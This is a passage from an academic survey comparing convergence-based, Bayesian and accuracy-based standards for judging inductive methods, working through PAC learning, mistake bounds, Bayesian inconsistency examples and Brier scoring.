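Numbers like these can count against a method that achievabilism favours, such as the listing method for the urn. After 738 draws, the observed frequency is within 0.05 of the true proportion with at least 95% probability. The listing method with the n^(−1/4) tolerance needs more than 160,000 draws for the same guarantee, because until then it can output 1/2 when the true proportion is a little over 0.55.

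The lack of a uniform guarantee also matters in causal inference. Since the early 1990s, researchers have had procedures that can sometimes infer from observational data alone that one variable does not cause another, even if the two have unobserved common causes. These procedures are pointwise consistent, but Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, proved that no uniformly consistent test exists for causal effects in this setting. In their example, X is the number of cigarettes someone smokes in a year, Y is a measure of later disease, and Z stands for the unobserved common causes. If X affects Y with strength b, and Z affects X with strength a and Y with strength c, then the covariance of X and Y is b + ac. With b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, smoking has a large effect on disease but the correlation between them is zero.

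The procedures assume that exact cancellations like this do not happen, so they take zero correlation to mean no effect. But the assumption still permits b = 0.7201, which leaves a correlation of 0.0001 that would take something like a hundred million observations to detect. For every sample size, some large effect produces a correlation too small to detect. Excluding near-cancellations as well would set a minimum size for the correlation that a large effect can produce, but that is a much stronger assumption.

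### Learning a classifier from a stated number of examples

In statistical learning theory, the definition of success includes a sample size. A set H of classifiers is learnable if there are a method and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε, δ and distribution D, and every sample size of at least m(ε, δ), the method has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a classifier whose risk is within ε of the lowest in H. Sterkenburg (2024) points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the required sample size depends on H but not on the unknown D. This is uniform convergence for the problem of finding the best classifier in H. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant formulated it in 1984, and it is usually called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

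In the simplest case, H is finite and contains a perfect classifier. The method returns any classifier that makes no errors on the sample. It goes wrong only if some classifier with a risk above ε gets every example right by luck. For a single such classifier, the chance of this on n independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that at least one classifier is so lucky is no more than the sum of the separate chances, hence at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ, where |H| is the number of classifiers. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), the bound is no more than δ once

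n ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

With 1,000 classifiers, a permitted risk of 5% and 95% confidence, this gives ln(20,000)/0.05 ≈ 198.1, so 199 examples are enough. A million classifiers would need only 337, because the required number of examples grows with the logarithm of |H|.

Usually no classifier in H is perfect. The natural method is then to return the one with the fewest errors on the sample, which learning theorists call empirical risk minimization. Suppose that every classifier's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its risk. Then the chosen classifier's risk is at most ε/2 above its error rate. That error rate is no higher than the best classifier's, which is at most ε/2 above the best classifier's risk. So the chosen classifier's risk is within ε of the best classifier's. For 1,000 classifiers, Hoeffding's inequality and the same summing of chances show that 8,478 examples are enough, compared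 with 199 when one classifier is perfect. Learning theorists call this closeness of error rates to risks across all of H "uniform convergence". Sterkenburg also calls it "what you see is what you get", which is less confusing in a report about convergence to the truth.

If H is infinite, its size no longer helps, but the variety of ways it can label a sample still does. H shatters a set of features if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some classifier in H makes that assignment. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Rules of the form "tasty if the pitch is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single melon either label but can never call the lower-pitched of two melons tasty and the higher-pitched one not. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, which goes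 back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, states that H is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that empirical risk minimization then learns it.

If H has infinite VC dimension, no stated number of examples can guarantee a low error, for much the same reason as in the raven case. For any n, H shatters some set of 2n features, and we can suppose these are equally likely. A learner given n examples sees at most n of them. Averaged over all possible labellings, it mislabels half of the rest, so its average error is at least 1/4. Some labelling therefore gives an expected error of at least 1/4, even though H contains a perfect classifier for it. Lin (2025), in *A Plea for History and Philosophy of Statistics and Machine Learning*, credits an impossibility result of this kind to Luc Devroye in 1982 and notes that a widely used textbook calls it the no-free-lunch theorem.

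### When the amount may depend on the truth

When no single sample size works for every classifier in H, a guarantee can let the sample size depend on which classifier is correct. Benedek and Itai proved that, when H contains a perfect classifier, this weaker guarantee is achievable exactly if H is a union of countably many sets of finite VC dimension. One such H is the set of all classifiers that separate two categories by a polynomial curve. Its VC dimension is infinite, but those using curves of any given degree form a set of finite VC dimension.

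A countable list of classifiers, one of them perfect, illustrates such a guarantee. The method returns the first classifier on the list that makes no errors on the sample, and the k-th classifier gets a share of 0.05/2ᵏ from the 5% allowance for bad luck. By the earlier calculation, with a probability of at least 95%, every classifier that makes no errors on n examples has a risk of at most (k ln 2 + ln 20)/n, where k is its place on the list. If the perfect classifier is tenth, 199 examples ensure a risk of at most 5%. If it is thousandth, the bound requires 13,923. The learner cannot know in advance how many examples she needs. Once she has the data, however, she can see how far down the list her classifier is and calculate a bound on its risk, which is much of what the advocates of stated amounts wanted.

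Universal consistency requires a method's risk to approach the lowest possible value under every distribution, but it sets no bound on how long this takes. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some methods achieve it, such as classifying each object like its nearest neighbours in the data. A second no-free-lunch result shows that no method can guarantee a rate of convergence that holds for every distribution. For any method and any sequence of error rates that goes to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution under which the method's expected error is at or above that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes.

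Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, argue that the PAC standard is too pessimistic to describe practice well. The worst distribution for 100 examples may differ from the worst for 1,000, but a real learner faces one source of data and chooses how much to collect. Suppose a rare feature has probability p, and the learner knows the category of every object without it. If objects with the feature belong to category 1, but she assumes they don't until she sees one, her expected error after n examples is p(1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, this is about 0.00007 after 500 examples, and it keeps falling exponentially as n grows. But the worst p for 500 examples is about 0.002, which makes the error about ten times as large. When p is the worst one for each n, the error falls only in proportion to 1/n.

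Bousquet and colleagues therefore asked how fast a method can make the expected error fall under every distribution when the constants may differ between distributions. They proved that there are only three possible answers for any H with at least three classifiers, assuming that H contains classifiers of arbitrarily small risk.

| Best achievable rate | Example of H | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
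| Exponential, e^(−n) | thresholds at whole numbers | no infinite Littlestone tree |
| Linear, 1/n | thresholds at any real number | an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree |
| Arbitrarily slow | all classifiers on the real numbers | an infinite VCL tree |

A Littlestone tree is a branching sequence of features in which each feature depends on the labels so far and, whatever those labels are, some classifier in H fits them. In a VCL (VC–Littlestone) tree, the features come in groups of one, then two, then three, and so on, and every labelling of each group must be possible. Thresholds at whole numbers have no infinite Littlestone tree because, once some number has the label 1, only finitely many thresholds at or below it remain. Thresholds at real numbers do have one, because there are always more thresholds between any two real numbers.

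A fast rate of this kind does not imply PAC learnability. For example, suppose the objects are divided into blocks of size one, two, three and so on, and H contains every classifier that assigns 1 to some objects in a single block and 0 to everything else. H shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and no sample size is enough for every distribution. Yet its universal rate is exponential, because a single object with the label 1 identifies the block and leaves finitely many candidates. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends this work to problems in which H need not contain a nearly perfect classifier.

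Defenders of stated amounts can reply that a rate with unknown constants is not an amount of data. If a learner knows only that the error is at most Ce^(−cn), where C and c depend on the unknown distribution, she cannot work out when to stop. But once she has settled on a classifier, she can test it on 738 fresh examples. By the calculation for the coin, its error rate on them will be within 0.05 of its risk with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution. This test lets her recognise a poor classifier, but it does not ensure that she ever finds a good one.

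### Counting mistakes instead of examples

Guarantees also vary in strength when the data are not a random sample. Suppose an opponent fixes a target classifier in H and presents objects in any order. The learner predicts each object's label and then finds out the correct one. She wants to make only finitely many mistakes, and the guarantees differ in how much she can know in advance about how many she will make.

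In the best case, a single bound on the number of mistakes holds for every target. If the target is one of 1,000 classifiers, a learner who predicts with the majority of those that fit the data so far makes at most nine mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that the lowest possible bound is the depth of the deepest Littlestone tree for H, now called the Littlestone dimension of H. A learner achieves this bound by always predicting the label that, if correct, would leave the set of classifiers with the higher dimension, so every mistake lowers the dimension.

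Thresholds at whole numbers have infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can start with any number of them and halve the set with each question, forcing a mistake each time. But a learner who works through a list of the thresholds, moving to the next whenever she makes a mistake, makes at most t − 1 mistakes if the target is the t-th, a bound that depends on the target. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, proved that a bound for each target is achievable exactly when H is a union of countably many sets H₁, H₂, … of finite Littlestone dimension. The learner runs Littlestone's method for every Hₙ side by side and follows whichever has the lowest sum of n and its mistakes so far. If the target is in H_k, which has dimension d, the k-th method's sum never exceeds d + k. She therefore follows only the first d + k methods, each only while its sum is at most d + k,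 and makes at most (d + k)² mistakes.

Earlier theory had guaranteed success only for countable H. Lu's condition also covers some uncountable sets, such as the set of classifiers that each give the label 1 to exactly one real number. A learner that predicts 0 until the 1 appears makes at most one mistake.

The weakest of these guarantees is that the learner makes finitely many mistakes on each sequence, with no bound that depends on the target alone. Lu gives an example of a problem where only this guarantee is possible. It uses the countable ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2, … come ω, ω + 1 and so on, through uncountably many positions. Any sequence that keeps moving down through them ends after finitely many steps, but a step down from ω can land on any whole number, so the number of steps has no limit set in advance. Each target labels the positions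 below some ordinal α with 1 and all others with 0. The learner starts by predicting 1 everywhere, and after each mistake she lowers her guess of the threshold to the position where she was wrong. Her guess can only move down finitely many times, so she makes finitely many mistakes. A bound for each target would require dividing the targets into countably many sets of finite Littlestone dimension. Every such set is finite here, and countably many finite sets can't cover uncountably many targets.

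In September 2026, Lu (2026), in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, settled which sets H allow this weakest guarantee. Call a finite set of labelled objects a record if it fits some target in H. Given any ordering of all the records, the selected evidence of a record is whichever of its subsets comes earliest in the ordering. A learner can be sure of making finitely many mistakes exactly when some ordering meets two conditions:

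- Records that give opposite labels to the same object have different selected evidence.
- No infinite sequence of records that all fit the same target keeps moving earlier in the ordering.

An ordering like this gives the learner a way to predict. She finds the selected evidence of everything she has seen so far, then predicts the label that records with the same selected evidence give to the new object, or 0 if none of them includes it. By the first condition, these records never disagree. As her own record grows it gains subsets, so its selected evidence either stays the same or is replaced by a set earlier in the ordering, and every mistake forces a replacement. Infinitely many mistakes would therefore break the second condition. For instance, if each target gives the label 1 to only finitely many objects, a suitable ordering makes the selected evidence the set of examples labelled 1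 so far, and the learner predicts 0 for everything else. To prove the converse, Lu takes any successful learner, shows her only examples that she gets wrong, and orders the records by the resulting histories. OpenAI's GPT models contributed substantially to the proof, and Lu has published a formalisation of the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

If there are countably many possible objects, Lu's theorem implies that this guarantee is achievable exactly when H is countable. A countable H also allows a bound for each target, so the two weaker guarantees differ only when there are uncountably many possible objects.

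Even the strongest mistake bound doesn't give an amount of data after which the learner will make no more mistakes. The learner looking for the one real number with the label 1 makes at most one mistake, but that mistake could come at the first object or the billionth. A mistake bound is useful to someone who wants to limit total errors over a lifetime of predictions, but it doesn't assure anyone that a particular prediction will be right.

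### What the guarantee justifies

A PAC guarantee is relative to the set H that the user chose, and even the best classifier in H may be a poor one, as in the watermelon example. Sterkenburg therefore calls the justification model-relative, and uses it in a means–ends argument for simplicity. The argument is that we should aim to have the guarantee, and having it requires a simple H, meaning one with a finite and preferably low VC dimension, so we should keep H simple.

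H is simple in this sense if it can fit few patterns. The functions sin(αx) are not simple in this sense, because they have an infinite VC dimension despite having a single parameter α (Sterkenburg 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). The argument does not assume that the truth is simple, but its second premise is weak, as Sterkenburg acknowledges. Someone who cared only about the guarantee would choose an H with a single classifier, which leaves nothing to learn from the data. Knowledge of the subject is needed to choose an H rich enough to contain a good classifier.

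Current machine learning mostly starts with very rich sets of classifiers, so the advice to keep H simple seldom applies. Sterkenburg's sequel therefore defends a different rule, structural risk minimization. This rule chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of its error rate on the sample and a penalty. The penalty grows with the VC dimension of the part of H that contains the classifier, and it is smaller for parts to which the user gave more weight beforehand. The listing method for classifiers is a simple relative of this rule. Sterkenburg again argues from means to ends, that a user who wants bounds of this kind for a rich H has to give up some fit for simplicity.

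Sterkenburg also warns that the 95% applies to the method before anyone draws the sample. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 coins are fair and a rule has a 5% chance of error for every coin. It will label about 50 fair coins unfair, along with nine or ten unfair ones. About five in six of its "unfair" verdicts are therefore false, although the guarantee holds exactly. Applying the guarantee to a particular coin takes a further argument, such as Fisher's, that if the verdict is wrong then something very improbable has happened, or Neyman's, that following the rule is a good policy. Sterkenburg assumes that frequentist guarantees provide justification, but an opponent need not accept this.

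### Asking for uniformity where it can be had

Convergentists can accept most of this case, because they also want uniform convergence where it is achievable. Lin traces the convergentist position to Neyman and Pearson's own work. In their 1933 paper, Neyman and Pearson looked for uniformly most powerful tests, meaning that no other test with the same cap on false rejections does better in any world where the hypothesis is false. They found such tests for "the bias is at most 0.5" but not for "the bias is exactly 0.5". The best test against a bias of 0.6 rejects when there are many heads and the best against 0.4 rejects when there are few, so no test is best against both.

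In 1936 they responded by lowering the standard for the second kind of problem only. They looked for the most powerful test among the unbiased ones, which are at least as likely to reject the hypothesis when it is false as when it is true. For classifiers, the same policy means requiring PAC learning when the VC dimension is finite and a weaker form of consistency when it is not. For the ravens, it means requiring only pointwise convergence, since no method could guarantee success after a stated number of observations.

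The reply works against anyone who says that a question without a stated number is not worth asking. Some people want to know whether all ravens are black, and a guarantee that applies only when at least 1% of ravens are white answers a different question. The reply is less successful against someone with a fixed amount of data, because pointwise convergence allows a method to behave in any way on that data. This is roughly Carnap's complaint about the long run.

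Adding uniformity to the list of standards is not enough either. Both the observed frequency and the listing method converge uniformly when the aim is to get within 0.05 of the proportion in the urn, but the listing method needs more than 200 times as many draws. An achievabilist who takes limits on data seriously therefore has to rank methods by how much data they need.

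## The case for Bayesian evaluation

Bayesians compare methods at whatever amount of data the inquirer has, without a hierarchy of convergence standards. They rank methods by expected loss, which is the average loss across possible worlds, weighted by how probable the inquirer thinks each world is. A method's poor performance in one world therefore matters little if she thinks that world is very improbable.

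Her opinions take the form of credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Her prior consists of her credences before the data come in, and her posterior of her credences afterwards. Bayesians require credences to be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. They also require her to respond to evidence E by conditionalization:

posterior credence in H = prior credence in (H and E) / prior credence in E.

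The best-known argument for coherence is that an incoherent person will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Someone with credence 0.6 that a coin is fair and credence 0.6 that it is not will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the coin is fair, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is not. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way.

### Expected loss and worst case

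Suppose a coin is either fair or a trick coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the inquirer has five tosses to find out which. One method answers Trick after four or five heads and Fair otherwise. Another always answers Fair. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, so a method's risk in a world, meaning its average loss there, is its chance of error. Its Bayes risk is the average of its risks in the two worlds, weighted by the prior probability of each.

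| Method | Risk if the coin is fair | Risk if it is a trick coin | Bayes risk, 5% credence in Trick | Bayes risk, 50% credence in Trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick after four or five heads | 18.8% | 26.3% | 19.1% | 22.5% |
| Always Fair | 0% | 100% | 5% | 50% |

In its worst case the four-heads method errs 26% of the time and the other method always errs. An inquirer with only 5% credence in Trick should nevertheless prefer to answer Fair whatever happens. No method has a lower Bayes risk for her, because even five heads in a row raise her credence in Trick only to

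0.05 × 0.8⁵ / (0.05 × 0.8⁵ + 0.95 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.36.

With ten tosses, she should answer Trick after nine or ten heads. She doesn't need to work this out in advance. Ritov (2025) points out in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* that choosing the method with the lowest Bayes risk beforehand normally leads to the same answer as choosing the one with the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

If the coin came from a box in which one coin in twenty is a trick coin, frequentists would accept this calculation too. Bayesians use it even when the 5% is only the inquirer's opinion. They justify this partly with a theorem of Abraham Wald's. A method is admissible if no other method has a risk at least as low in every world and lower in some. Wald showed that, roughly speaking, every admissible method either has the lowest Bayes risk for some prior or is a limit of methods that do. Always answering Fair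 is best if the credence in Trick is 5%, and the four-heads method is best if it is 50%. Someone who chooses between them is in effect choosing a prior, even if she claims not to have one. Leonard Savage added that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if she were maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution.

Bayesian evaluation also gives a definite answer to the gambler with an urn and a fixed number of draws. If she thinks the urn probably holds ten balls, minimising expected loss leads her to guess an exact simple fraction, as in the listing method. If she thinks it holds thousands, it leads her to guess something close to the observed frequency. She does not have to decide whether, in general, being exactly right matters more than keeping errors small.

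### Convergence by the reasoner's own lights

With more and more tosses, the Bayesian's credence in the true answer about the coin goes to one. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this happens very generally. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller 2018) gives a full proof. Suppose that the worlds differ in a parameter θ, that the data are independent draws from a distribution P_θ, and that different values of θ give different distributions. Then any prior assigns probability one to some set of values of θ for which the posterior converges to the truth. For every θ in this set and every neighbourhood of θ, the posterior credence in that neighbourhood goes to one with probability one under P_θ.

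The main idea of the proof is that a coherent reasoner's present credence equals the average of the credences she expects to have later. A sequence of credences with this property is a martingale and converges with probability one. Her credences therefore approach those she would have if she saw the whole infinite data sequence. That sequence determines θ, because its long-run frequencies show which distribution the data come from.

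The theorem leaves open which worlds lie outside the set. If someone is certain that a coin is fair, the theorem holds for her prior, but the set contains only the fair coin. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the set very large. If her prior density is positive at every bias between 0 and 1, the theorem alone shows that the exceptions have total length zero. For coins there are in fact no exceptions, because *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) states that the posterior converges to the true bias exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every interval around it.

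How reassuring Doob's result is depends on where the prior comes from. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, calls it "completely satisfactory" if the parameter is drawn at random from a known distribution. But if the parameter is fixed and unknown, and the prior is only a convenient way to calculate estimates, a statistician needs to know which parameter values are exceptions to the result. The philosopher Gordon Belot goes further and considers a reasoner overconfident if she is certain that she will eventually succeed.

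### Priors that lead to a falsehood

There are serious exceptions to convergence when the number of possible outcomes is infinite, as with a die whose faces are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, which is geometric with parameter 1/4, yet the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. In 1965 he showed that such failures are typical, in the topological sense that the pairs of prior and true distribution for which the posterior converges form a meagre set. Some Bayesians answered that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at priors that practising statisticians had proposed.

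In their best-known example, a scientist measures a quantity θ and knows only that her measurement errors are distributed symmetrically around zero. She uses a normal prior for θ and, for the errors, a Dirichlet process, the standard prior over whole distributions, centred on the bell-shaped but heavy-tailed Cauchy curve. If no measurement repeats, then for some error distributions her estimate of θ is essentially the one she would make if she knew that the errors followed the Cauchy curve. The posterior density at θ is then roughly proportional to the product of 1/(1 + (X − θ)²) over all measurements X.

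Now suppose that the true value is 0 and that the errors cluster tightly around +2 and −2. At θ = 0 every measurement contributes a factor of about 1/5, so a pair of measurements, one from each cluster, contributes 1/25. At θ = √3 ≈ 1.73 the measurement near 2 contributes 0.93 and the one near −2 contributes 0.067, which makes 1/16 for the pair. After 100 measurements, half from each cluster, the posterior favours 1.73 over the truth by a factor of about five billion, and −1.73 just as strongly. The estimate therefore ends up near one of these values, depending on which cluster happens to have more measurements. Diaconis and Freedman smoothed the clusters into a density with its highest peak at zero and still got this result. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to the truth.

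Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a simpler failure, which Linero had met as a reviewer. The analyst in that case wanted to express ignorance about how much weight a prior guess deserved. To see what goes wrong, imagine a traveller who guesses that waiting times for her bus are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes. In fact they are spread evenly between 0 and 10. She uses a Dirichlet process centred on her guess, with a number α that states how many observations the guess is worth. After N waits, her estimate of the distribution is

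α/(α + N) × her guess + N/(α + N) × the observed frequencies.

For any fixed α, the weight on the guess goes to zero as N grows. But she does not know what α should be, so she puts a prior on α as well and infers it from the data.

A distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process always consists of separate spikes, so it should produce exact repeats. After j different waits, the chance that the next one is different again is α/(α + j). Precisely measured waits never repeat, which by her prior is strong evidence that α is large. The probability of 100 different waits is about 0.6 if α is 10,000, and about 10⁻⁷¹ if α is 10. Her credences therefore move towards larger and larger values of α as the data grow, and the weight on the guess need not vanish. If her prior for α is exponential with mean 1/c, the ratio α/N settles at the value t that solves

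1/t − ln(1 + 1/t) = c.

| Her prior for α | Weight on the guess in the end | Share of waits she ends up thinking are over 10 minutes (truth: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 0% | 0% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 32% | 16% |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 66% | 33% |
| Half-Cauchy | 100% | 50% |

In the last three rows she remains convinced that some waits are longer than ten minutes, however many buses arrive sooner. The heavy-tailed half-Cauchy prior, which seems the least restrictive about α, does worst. With any of the four priors for α, her overall prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution. Her failure to converge does not conflict with Doob's theorem. Her prior gives probability one to discrete distributions, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence to a continuous one.

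In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found conditions that guarantee convergence in particular worlds. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from the true distribution P₀, which is the average of ln(p₀/p) over data from P₀ and measures how fast evidence accumulates against P when P₀ is true. As Kleijn (2016) states the theorem in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, the posterior concentrates around P₀ if two conditions hold. First, for every δ > 0, the prior must give positive probability to the set of distributions whose divergence is below δ. Second, for any given neighbourhood of P₀, there must be tests that distinguish P₀ from everything outside it, with error probabilities that go to zero uniformly. The distributions outside then lose credibility at a fixed exponential rate, while those with a small enough divergence lose it more slowly and eventually outweigh them, however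 little prior probability they had.

The traveller's priors all fail Schwartz's condition, because a distribution made of spikes has infinite divergence from a continuous one. Her half-normal prior converges anyway, so the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. According to the online notebook *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008), conditions like this usually guarantee that non-Bayesian methods converge as well, so they give Bayesian methods no special advantage.

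### Convergence as a constraint on priors

Kleijn concludes from these failures that frequentists demand more of a prior than Doob's theorem provides and must restrict their choice of priors. Lin turns this demand into a norm for Bayesians, called Bayesian consistency, and credits the norm to Freedman. A prior is Bayesian consistent if, in every world the background assumptions allow, conditionalization makes the posterior concentrate on the truth with chance approaching one.

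A reasoner can have a consistent prior without giving up any opinion she actually holds. For a die with infinitely many faces, Freedman showed that she can hold any opinion about the chances of the first thousand faces, or of any finite number. She then completes the prior by "stick-breaking", which gives each further face a random share of the remaining probability. Under mild conditions, her opinions then converge to the truth in every world.

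Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, argues that norms of this kind can be as fundamental as coherence. Lin compares conditionalization to a seesaw. It connects priors to posteriors, so a constraint on the posterior end moves the prior end too. In the raven problem, let p* be the prior credence that all ravens are black, and pₙ the credence that the first white raven will be the n-th. By conditionalization, the credence in Yes after n black ravens is

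p* / (1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ)).

For the credence in Yes to approach one, p* must be positive and the credences p*, p₁, p₂, … must add up to exactly one. Suppose p* is 0.1 and p₁, p₂, … add up to only 0.4. The reasoner is then 90% sure that a white raven will turn up, but never more than 40% sure that it will turn up by any given stage. As she sees more black ravens, her credence in Yes rises toward 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, but never exceeds it.

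Standard probability theory excludes this prior through the axiom of countable additivity. Bruno de Finetti rejected the axiom as a general requirement because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for each whole number. Bayesians who care about convergence have usually derived it from countable additivity. Lin instead uses convergence to justify as much additivity as the raven problem needs, so the lottery can remain an open question.

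Lin's most ambitious example is the problem of fitting a curve without assuming anything about its form. Model M_k contains the step functions that are constant on each of 2ᵏ equal intervals, so a higher k means a more complex model. In Lin's account of a 1998 theorem by Diaconis and Freedman, a countably additive prior that spreads over the whole of every model converges to the truth only if its probabilities for the models fall faster than 1/2ᵏ, and even faster than 1/k!. Convergence would therefore require a strong version of Ockham's razor, which coherence alone does not.

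The original result seems less favourable. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, report that the estimates converge for every curve if the prior within each model is standard normal and infinitely many models have positive weight. Weights that fall as slowly as 1/k² would be enough. When the priors within the models are flat, the estimates are usually inconsistent. The razor therefore appears to depend on the prior within each model, and does not follow from convergence alone.

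Lin considers four objections to norms on posteriors. One is that they are redundant, since the prior and the evidence already fix the posterior. Lin answers that coherence does not require anyone to have a credence in every proposition. An inquirer may begin with only her background assumptions, and norms on posteriors can then guide her as she forms the rest of her prior. This is a good answer for the traveller, who had no opinion about α until her software required one, but it does not help with someone who already has a complete set of credences.

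The next objection is that a person whose coherent prior violates some further norm cannot correct it without new evidence, because conditionalization forbids the change. Lin replies that the same argument would defeat almost every other proposed norm, including the rule that credences should match known chances. Conditionalization describes an ideal and does not cover what to do once a reasoner has fallen short of another ideal. De Finetti and Savage allowed people to reassign their credences without new evidence when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. A strict subjectivist can still accept the consequence that Lin finds absurd and reject all norms beyond coherence and conditionalization.

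Lin answers the complaint that we are all dead in the long run by asking us to imagine a reasoner who has seen an enormous number of ravens, all black, in a world where all ravens are black. Surely her credence that all ravens are black should be high, say above 0.9. The case is unrealistic, but so are the brains in vats that epistemologists use to test theories of justification. Lin obtains the convergence norm by raising the threshold from 0.9 towards one, and conditionalization then connects the imagined case to the reasoner's current prior. Lin answers the worry that different problems seem to call for different convergence norms by extending achievabilism to credences.

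### The subjectivist's answer

A subjective Bayesian holds that credences need only be coherent. On this view, a reasoner need not care whether she would converge to the truth in worlds that her prior excludes. Diaconis and Freedman agree for someone with a sharply defined prior, and call inconsistency on a set of prior probability zero "an irrelevant nuisance" for her. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* similarly describes a true subjective Bayesian as someone who would never add probability to troublesome cases just to secure convergence there. She might still learn from an example of inconsistency that the prior she wrote down did not match her actual credences.

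Diaconis and Freedman recommend using examples in this way. In their "what if" method, a statistician invents data, calculates the posterior and asks whether she would accept it. The traveller could have imagined a thousand different waits under ten minutes, calculated the posterior from her half-Cauchy prior, and reconsidered that prior. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when every other Bayesian is sure that her own predictions and those from this prior will eventually merge. Consistency is therefore a condition for agreement, so even a subjectivist who rejects talk of true parameters can care about it.

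Ritov doubts that anyone can have a sharp prior when a problem has thousands of parameters. Suppose a statistician sees no connection between a great many unknown quantities and treats them as independent in her prior. This commits her to near certainty that the first half and the second half have almost the same average, though she probably never meant to rule out a difference. Small disagreements between priors also become extreme. Suppose one person expects four million quantities to vary normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another expects them to vary in the same way around 0.002. The average of all the quantities has a standard deviation of only 0.0005 under either prior, so the two expected averages are four standard deviations apart, and each person is almost certain that the other is wrong. A theorem that guarantees convergence for almost all worlds under one of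 these priors then guarantees almost nothing under the other.

Ritov's examples include sampling with unequal chances. Suppose that a survey samples each household in one half of a town with probability 0.3 and each household in the other half with probability 0.1, and that 60% of the first half own a cat but only 40% of the second. The true share is 50%, but about 55% of the sampled households own a cat. A frequentist corrects for this by weighting each answer by the inverse of its sampling probability. A subjective Bayesian who sees no link between cat ownership and sampling probability has no reason to use the weights. She could easily allow for a link with two groups, but this is much harder when every household has its own probability and she cannot foresee what pattern to look for.

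Ritov grants that some prior will usually reproduce the frequentist's good estimate, as one would expect from Wald's theorem. But such a prior often depends on the sample size, or on which feature of the data the statistician wants to estimate, and nobody's beliefs about the world depend on those things. Subjectivists who use such priors give up their own justification for them. The same problem arises for Lin, who wants convergence norms to shape an inquirer's real credences. If an inquirer picks a prior only because it converges, it is unclear why she should believe the posterior.

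### Two priors for the bus

Suppose the traveller has to choose between two priors for α, a half-normal with scale 1,000 and an exponential with mean 0.01. Only the half-normal prior is consistent. With the exponential prior, the weight on her guess stays at about 0.9%, so she will always think that about 0.5% of waits are longer than ten minutes. With the half-normal prior, the weight goes to zero, but so slowly that it is still one third after 1.8 million waits. At that point, though she has never waited more than ten minutes, she thinks that about 17% of waits are longer than that.

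A convergentist Bayesian has to reject the exponential prior, since consistent priors are available, and may accept the half-normal one. A Bayesian who asks only for coherence has no objection to either, and would tell the traveller to use whichever matches her opinion. This Bayesian would add that neither prior matches if the traveller expects precisely measured waits never to repeat, because both priors give repeats probability 1.

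The exponential prior is clearly better for any number of bus journeys the traveller could make. Lin's thought experiment also supports it here, since the half-normal prior still gives an absurd answer after 1.8 million waits, which is a great deal of data. To exclude the half-normal prior, a convergentist has to add a requirement about speed of convergence, which Lin's hierarchy allows. The coherence-only Bayesian can then ask why, if speed matters, a permanent error of half a percentage point should disqualify the exponential prior.

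## The case for judging methods by accuracy

The traveller's exponential prior never brings her to the truth, yet it would serve her better than the consistent prior on any bus journey she could make. One explanation is that opinions and predictions should be close to the truth when someone needs them, and that convergence matters only as far as it helps. Some epistemologists apply this idea to credences and try to derive the rules of Bayesian reasoning from it. Some statisticians and philosophers of science apply it to statistical models, and prefer the model that will predict best over the one that is true.

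### Scoring credences

The usual measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. Write c(X) for someone's credence in a proposition X, and let w(X) be 1 if X is true in world w and 0 if it is false. The Brier score of her credences in w is

B(c, w) = Σ (c(X) − w(X))²,

where the sum covers every proposition under consideration. A score of zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse.

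The person with credence 0.6 that a coin is fair and 0.6 that it is not gets a score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. If both credences were 0.5, her score would be 0.50 either way. So she can know, before she has any evidence about the coin, that the 0.5 credences are closer to the truth. The philosopher James Joyce argued for coherence this way in 1998, because the argument from bets gives only a practical reason to be coherent.

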